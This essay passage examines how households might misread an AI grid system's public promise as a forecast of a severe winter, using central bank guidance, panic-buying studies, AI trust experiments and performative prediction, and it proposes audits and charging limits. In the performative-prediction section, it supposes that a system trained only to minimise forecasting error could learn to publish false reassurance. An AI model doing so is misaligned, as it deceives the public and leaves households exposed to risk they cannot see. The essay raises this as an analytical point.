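Suppose households normally see a 10 percent chance of a severe winter, and think the system would make this announcement before every severe winter and before a third of ordinary ones. In 100 winters they would expect to hear it 40 times, 10 of them before severe winters, so hearing it raises their estimate to 25 percent. If a $200 home battery would save a household $1,000 in a severe winter, it is worth buying once the chance exceeds 20 percent. A household would therefore buy one if it took the announcement as a forecast, but not if it recognised a promise made regardless of the weather, because its estimate would stay at 10 percent.

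Each battery draws 2 kilowatts while it charges. The table assumes that all the new owners charge on the same cold evening.

| Households charging batteries | Extra demand (MW) | Total demand (MW) | Emergency reserve left (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 20% | 400 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 30% | 600 | 10,200 | 300 |
| 45% | 900 | 10,500 | 0 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 10,600 | Short by 100 |

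In the last row, the region has a blackout in an ordinary winter, even though the system kept its promise and the emergency plants ran at full power. Households would probably conclude that the announcement had been a warning. The invented numbers make a blackout easy to produce, since real batteries stop drawing power when full and would rarely all charge at once.

### What people assume an AI knows

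A grid system would have more information than households, including meter readings and the condition of every power station. The evidence on whether central banks know more than their audiences is mixed. Most of the professional forecasters Bauer and Swanson surveyed said they did not learn about the economy from the Fed, but they had their own models, and households have no model of the grid.

People may also believe that an AI can predict the future without any evidence that it can. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes, one holding $1 and the other holding either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the second box held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. Since the contents were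 already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In the largest study, 42 to 45 percent took only the second box, compared with 15 percent when a random device had supposedly filled it. Participants guessed that the AI would be right about 62 percent of the time, although they had no information about its accuracy and it was not predicting anything.

Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40 percent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That seems too high, because some people left the dollar even when a random device had filled the box. The AI label accounts for 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the study. In written scenarios, a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than an AI. Predicting a person's choice is also a different skill from predicting a power shortage, so the experiment only modestly supports the premise.

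The central bank case supports the second premise best, since a bank in a deep slump holds its rate at zero whether it is forecasting or promising. For an AI system, whether the premise holds depends on the promise. A promise to keep reserves ready could be heard as a forecast of cold, because keeping reserves is an ordinary precaution against it, but "I will report every power cut within an hour" implies nothing about the weather. Research on the pandemic suggests that such differences matter. Open Forum describes work by the economists Keane and Neal, who found that announcements of lockdowns set off consumer panic but those of travel restrictions did not.

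### Reassurance and empty shelves

In late February 2020 a rumour spread in Japan that toilet paper would run out. Factories had plenty, but shops sold out. Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2021), in *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption*, compared tweets with sales at 1,200 supermarkets. They estimated that about 112 million people could have seen only denials of the rumour, and about 0.3 million only the rumour. Seeing the rumour had over 100 times as much effect per person, but the denials reached so many more people that, in their model, the denials led to about three times as much extra buying as the rumour did.

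This is the closest real parallel to the grid example, but the evidence is weak. It covers 19 days, and people probably posted more denials because shelves were already emptying, so the panic may have caused the denials. In the study's simulations, denials reduced buying when the rumour spread easily.

The Japanese shoppers could also have stocked up without taking the denials for a hidden forecast, because people can infer from a denial that others may be stocking up. Monash Lens' *Empty shelves* points out that joining the queue is rational even for someone who knows that other shoppers are causing the shortage. Similarly, a household could believe everything the grid system says and still charge a battery because it expects its neighbours to.

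In a randomised trial, reassurance about food supplies did not backfire. Dutta-Powell, Powell and Fung (2023), in *Moral appeals reduce simulated panic buying behaviour*, described an imaginary lockdown to 2,002 Australians. Some of them also read that Australia produces three times as much food as it consumes and was "not going to run out". This message made people less likely to expect a shortage. It also seems to have lowered the share who bought more than they needed in a simulated purchase, from about 20 to 17 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. But the message gave a reason for confidence, which a bare promise does not, and participants had at most 50 cents at stake. Steven Taylor, who studies panic buying, told Fortune (2021) that lecturing people not to panic is counterproductive, though this is expert opinion rather than a test result.

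The premise that precautions can change the outcome has better support. Japan's shops ran out even though its factories had not. *ShortageSim* (2025) simulated drug shortages and found that early official warnings raised buyers' average stockpiling from 7.7 to 16.9 percent and left total supply almost unchanged. But those warnings were real, so the buyers had not misread anything.

A recent announcement by AI companies had several of the same features. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that weaknesses they had found in some of the internet's cryptography were not "an immediate threat to the public". They also said they were hurrying to replace the cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. They did not name the affected algorithms, so the public had to rely on their word and could have taken the hurry as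 a sign of danger.

Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, rose from about $43,300 to $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). That looks more like brief relief than alarm. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that conflicting warnings had already shaken markets that week, so the price is weak evidence of how traders understood this statement. The statement also came from companies, not an AI system.

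### Promises from chatbots

People sometimes rely on an AI's words even when they can see nothing that binds it to them. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated game in which each player gains in the short run by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated with a chatbot partner in 49 percent of rounds when they could not talk to it, and in 84 percent when they could chat once before each game. But these players could punish the chatbot in the next round, and it rarely betrayed anyone first, while a household that hears one announcement in October has neither advantage.

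The chatbot doesn't have to keep every promise to win people's cooperation. In an experiment with 1,152 people, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) found that AI agents that occasionally broke their promises still won as much cooperation as human partners did.

*Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023) found more suspicion. In its game, one player could send the other a promise, either in their own words or chosen from several that ChatGPT had written. When the ChatGPT messages were available, players made promises more often, but recipients believed them less. However, a person decided whether to keep the promise.

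These games test whether people trust a partner who has no private knowledge of any outside danger, so the partner's promise cannot reveal one. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people take a public AI system's promise about its own conduct as bad news.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem, performative prediction, in which publishing a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong.

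Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows when a forecaster uses a model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the outcomes that its own use produces:

θ_stable = the θ with the smallest average error on outcomes from D(θ_stable)

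A forecaster who retrains a stable model on the new outcomes gets the same model back.

Suppose that the grid system also publishes the chance of a blackout this winter and updates it regularly. Each extra point in the published figure raises the true chance by half a point, because more households charge batteries:

true chance = 4 + 0.5 × published chance

If the system publishes 4 percent, the true chance becomes 6. If it then publishes 6, the true chance becomes 7, and further updates approach 8, where the published and true figures agree. The forecast of 8 percent is accurate, but publishing it causes half of the risk.

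Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape. For the forecasts to settle in this example, each percentage point published must add less than one point to the true chance of a blackout. If each added 1.2 points, the forecasts would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and keep climbing until a blackout was certain.

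A stable forecast can have larger errors than an unstable one. If we count a blackout as 1 and no blackout as 0, the average squared error of the 8 percent forecast is 0.074. A forecast of zero would lower the true chance to 4 percent and the error to 0.04. So a system trained only to minimise its forecasting errors could learn to publish false reassurance. Households would be safer only until they noticed that the published figure never changed.

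More recently, Perdomo proved that even when the public responds strongly to forecasts, a forecaster who may randomise can always make predictions that match outcomes on average, but that these predictions can be nearly useless. In an extreme case, the true chance of a blackout always equals the published chance. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent are then all correct, but 50 percent is the least informative, and only 0 percent ensures there is no blackout.

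Sometimes no single forecast is stable. Suppose that any forecast above 50 percent makes the region import enough power to prevent a blackout, and that any lower forecast leads to one. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 100 percent forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) discuss an example like this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They prove that a forecaster can still achieve stability, however the public responds, by choosing at random among the successive models that certain standard learning methods produce. That may suit a bank scoring loans, but a grid operator would find it hard to justify choosing its winter forecast at random.

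Even when a single stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that when feedback is even slightly too strong to guarantee that retraining converges, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem with no known efficient solution. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding stable random mixtures with exponentially fewer trials. Reducing the number of trials would matter for a grid, because each one involves real households.

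The original framework assumes that the same model always produces the same response. Households violate that assumption if they learn from one winter how to interpret the next winter's promise. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to responses that depend on earlier models, but the mathematics cannot predict how households will actually respond.

### What a safety proof has to include

Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three parts of such a guarantee: a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification in the world model.

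For the grid, the specification could be that demand never exceeds supply. Suppose the world model assumes that everyone believes the promise and nobody buys a battery. Demand peaks at 9,600 MW, supply is 10,500 MW, and the verifier certifies the grid with 900 MW to spare. When the system makes its announcement, however, half of the households hear a warning, and there is a blackout. The proof is valid, but its world model left out the announcement's effect on demand.

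Let w be the share of households that hear a forecast of trouble and charge a battery. The grid is safe only if

9,600 + 2,000 × w ≤ 10,500

which means that w can be at most 45 percent. The proof therefore has to treat the audience's interpretation as a variable, much as the model of central bank promises did with the share of disbelievers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already requires the world model to cover every potential effect that matters to the specification, so a proof that ignores w fails the framework's own definition. Adding w to the equation is easy. Estimating it is much harder, because it depends on the wording of the announcement and on what people have seen the system do before.

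An engineer can avoid the estimate by making the grid safe for every value of w. With another 1,100 MW of reserves, the region could supply every household's battery at once. Limiting each battery's evening charging to 0.9 kilowatts would achieve the same thing without new power stations.

Statistical guarantees face a similar difficulty. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies forecasts that give a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The strength of the feedback determines both whether retraining converges and whether a forecaster can validly guarantee that probability.

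### How a grid differs from a central bank

At the lower bound, a central bank cannot cut its rate to offset the pessimism it has caused. A grid operator, however, can usually import power or pay factories to use less, so a misread promise may cost money without causing a blackout. The operator loses this advantage when every power station is running and no neighbour has power to sell.

The FOMC issues one statement for everyone, whereas an AI system may discuss its promise with thousands of people separately, in different words each time. The AI also has several audiences that watch one another, so a single number w cannot describe how they hear the promise. Households might recognise the promise while power traders hear a forecast of cold weather and bid up prices, and the higher prices might then alarm the households.

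An auditor could run a copy of the grid system on hundreds of mild and severe winters and count how often it makes the announcement, whereas nobody can rerun an FOMC meeting with a different economic forecast. Households in the example had to guess that the system makes the announcement before one ordinary winter in three. If the auditor found that it does so equally often before mild and severe winters, households could learn nothing about the weather from the announcement. They would have to trust the auditor, and the copy would have to behave like the real system. Asking the system itself would be a poor substitute, because models are bad at predicting their own behavior.

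A new AI system also has a short record, whereas traders learned the Fed's habits from decades of decisions. Retraining can make the AI's old record irrelevant, and people may learn slowly from the record it has. In one of Naito and Shirado's studies, participants saw five predictions and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. It was right about half the time at first, but their average estimate of its accuracy stayed near 58 percent.

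### Ways to prevent the misreading

The grid system could publish its forecast separately from its promise: "We expect an ordinary winter. We will keep emergency reserves available in any case." A household that believes the forecast has no reason to infer a different one from the promise. But households know that an operator expecting a severe winter might publish the same forecast to keep people calm. A forecast from an independent weather service would be more convincing, although it would not cover the condition of the power stations.

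Stating what the system would do without the promise would also help. Households could see that the action departs from the usual rule if they were told, "We would normally take the emergency plants off standby in January, but this year we will keep them ready until April." A system that learned its behaviour from data may have no simple rule to describe, but its developer could run a copy without the promise and publish what the copy does.

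A simpler solution is to make the same promise every October. Households would then hear it before all 100 winters, 10 of them severe, and their estimate would stay at 10 percent. But the region would have to pay for standby every year, and people would notice if the promise was ever missing.

Making a breach visible and costly addresses a different doubt, which is whether the promise will be kept. If the grid's owner must pay each household $50 when the emergency plants go off standby, people have more reason to believe that the reserves will be there, but they may still suspect that the region will need them. A $50 payment to each household after any blackout would address that suspicion too. It would cost the owner $50 million, or $2 million on average if the chance of a blackout is 4 percent and $12.5 million if it is 25 percent, so an owner who expected a bad winter would hesitate to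 offer it. A public display of the remaining reserves would also make a breach visible, but a falling number could start a rush to charge batteries.

None of this reassures a household that is mainly worried about its neighbours. In the Australian trial, a message that included the words "Most people do the right thing" reduced the share of people who bought more than they needed by 8 percentage points. Rune, Davis and Keech (2026), in *Reducing Panic Buying During Crisis Lockdowns*, also found that brief messages can reduce the thoughts that lead to panic buying, but have not yet tested them in a real crisis. About 80 percent of the Australians supported purchase limits in supermarkets. The grid's equivalent is the limit on evening charging, which would prevent a blackout whether people heard a promise or a warning.
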